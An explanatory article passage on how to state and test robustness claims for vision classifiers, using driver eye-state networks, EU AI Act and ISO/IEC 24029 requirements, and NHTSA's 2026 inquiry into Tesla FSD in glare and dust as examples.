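An older score for four of these networks, a weighted sum of accuracy, efficiency, robustness and explanation quality, gave a very different result. ShuffleNetV2 came first under all three original sets of weights, and under about 75% of the weightings Florez-Zela tried, because its speed and small size offset failures that would be unacceptable to drivers.

Strict minimums have drawbacks. A longer list of conditions gives a classifier more chances to fail, and 15 of the 21 conditions here are noise (three strengths, with five random draws of each). The worst condition may also be very rare. Finding half the blinks is a low requirement that Florez-Zela chose for comparing networks, so passing would not have shown that a network was safe. These are reasons to choose the conditions and minimums carefully and publish them in advance, but they don't justify going back to a single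 average.

### The parts of a complete claim

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, describe robustness as relative to three things: the change to the image, the design and training of the model, and the way researchers evaluate it. They found that clear definitions were lacking outside research on adversarial attacks. A certificate comes closer to a complete claim, since it has to state the kind of change and its limit. Test results need the same detail:

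- The corruption, including how the tester produced it. Darkening a file and dimming the lights are different tests.
- The range, in physical units or grey levels. "Severity 3" means nothing without the settings behind it. If the test used only three settings, the claim should list them.
- The data, including how the test images differ from the training images and how many separate people, objects or places they show.
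- The measure, with the result on clean images beside it and separate results for errors that have different consequences.
- The threshold that counts as a pass, set before the test.
- The conditions of use, such as the camera, the lighting and the kinds of object that might block the view.

Drenkow and colleagues' account of how an image is formed helps with the first and last of these. Weather, light and objects in the way affect the scene, a sensor records it, and software then processes or compresses the recording. A corruption can enter at any of these stages, and a test at a late stage may leave out effects from an earlier one. For instance, brightening a finished file cannot reproduce the loss of detail caused by overexposing the sensor.

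The results for the eye-state networks can show the difference between a vague claim and a complete one. The vague version would be "MobileNetV3-Large recognises drivers' eye state robustly". Suppose the developer had required a macro-F1 of at least 0.95 before testing. The complete version would then be:

> MobileNetV3-Large had a macro-F1 of 0.98 on 9,377 near-infrared pictures of single eyes, from five people absent from the training data. The score stayed above the required 0.95 when software multiplied the brightness by 0.5, 0.7 or 1.5, and under motion blur 5 pixels wide. It fell below 0.95 under motion blur 11 or 17 pixels wide, and under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, 25 or 40 grey levels. These results apply to cropped pictures of eyes from similar cameras. Nobody has tested the network with occlusion, compression or reflections.

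This version is longer and less flattering, but a car maker could act on it. It shows that the network needs a low-noise sensor or retraining, and that it needs testing on drivers with sunglasses or a hand near the face. It also shows how limited the evidence is, because five people cannot represent all drivers.

### No list of tests is complete

A tester can never include every corruption. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions at five severities, which makes 75 conditions. Pairing different corruptions adds 2,625 more, even ignoring order, and a real picture may be dark, noisy, blurred and partly covered at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the standard lists do not cover all real-world variation.

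A claim of robustness cannot extend to untested corruptions without further evidence, such as measurements showing that robustness to a tested corruption transfers to an untested one. The choice of tests is still not arbitrary. Leaving brightness changes and occlusion out of a test for an outdoor camera is an avoidable mistake, because both are well known and easy to simulate.

Lists of test corruptions also need to change over time. Yin and colleagues warn that developers can tune their methods to a fixed set of held-out corruptions, and they expect benchmarks to evolve as methods improve. They advise researchers to look for new weaknesses that their own methods introduce. A developer could keep a few corruptions secret from the team that trains the model, replace them once the team has seen the results, and add new ones based on failures seen in use.

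Finally, a system needs a safe response to conditions it wasn't tested on, such as requesting another picture, handing over to a person or stopping. This only works if the system can detect that its view has become poor, and that detection needs its own tests.

### Legal and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires robustness in "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in recruitment and critical infrastructure. In the version adopted that year, Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the level of accuracy and robustness found in testing, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. This comes close to requiring a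 measure and conditions of use, but the Act does not specify which corruptions to test or what score to reach.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act on high-risk systems that contains Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to let companies have the technical standards before the requirements take effect.

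The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess it. Part 2, a standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. Both are voluntary, and neither sets a pass mark for brightness changes or occlusion. A company that follows them still has to choose its corruptions, ranges and thresholds, and following them does not by itself show that it complies with the AI Act.

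### The US inquiry into Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) responds to poor visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone to perceive the road, and the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and raised it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, in March 2026.

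NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD either failed to detect that its view had deteriorated or warned the driver only just before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had updated the software that detects a degraded view, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

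The alleged defect is that FSD fails to notice poor visibility and warn the driver in time. Glare and dust would degrade any camera's view, and NHTSA is not treating that alone as a defect. It has not concluded that FSD is defective. We can't tell from nine crashes how often FSD fails in glare or dust, and NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the information that a complete claim of robustness would contain. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla has to give each figure separately for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, so an average over all driving would not be enough. Where it has the data, Tesla must also break the figures down by severity, for example by visibility range or fog density. NHTSA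 also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to alert the driver after recognising poor visibility.

Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for one question to 23 September. The regulator has not since announced a recall or closed the inquiry, which covers more than three million cars. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, if NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether the agency should force one.
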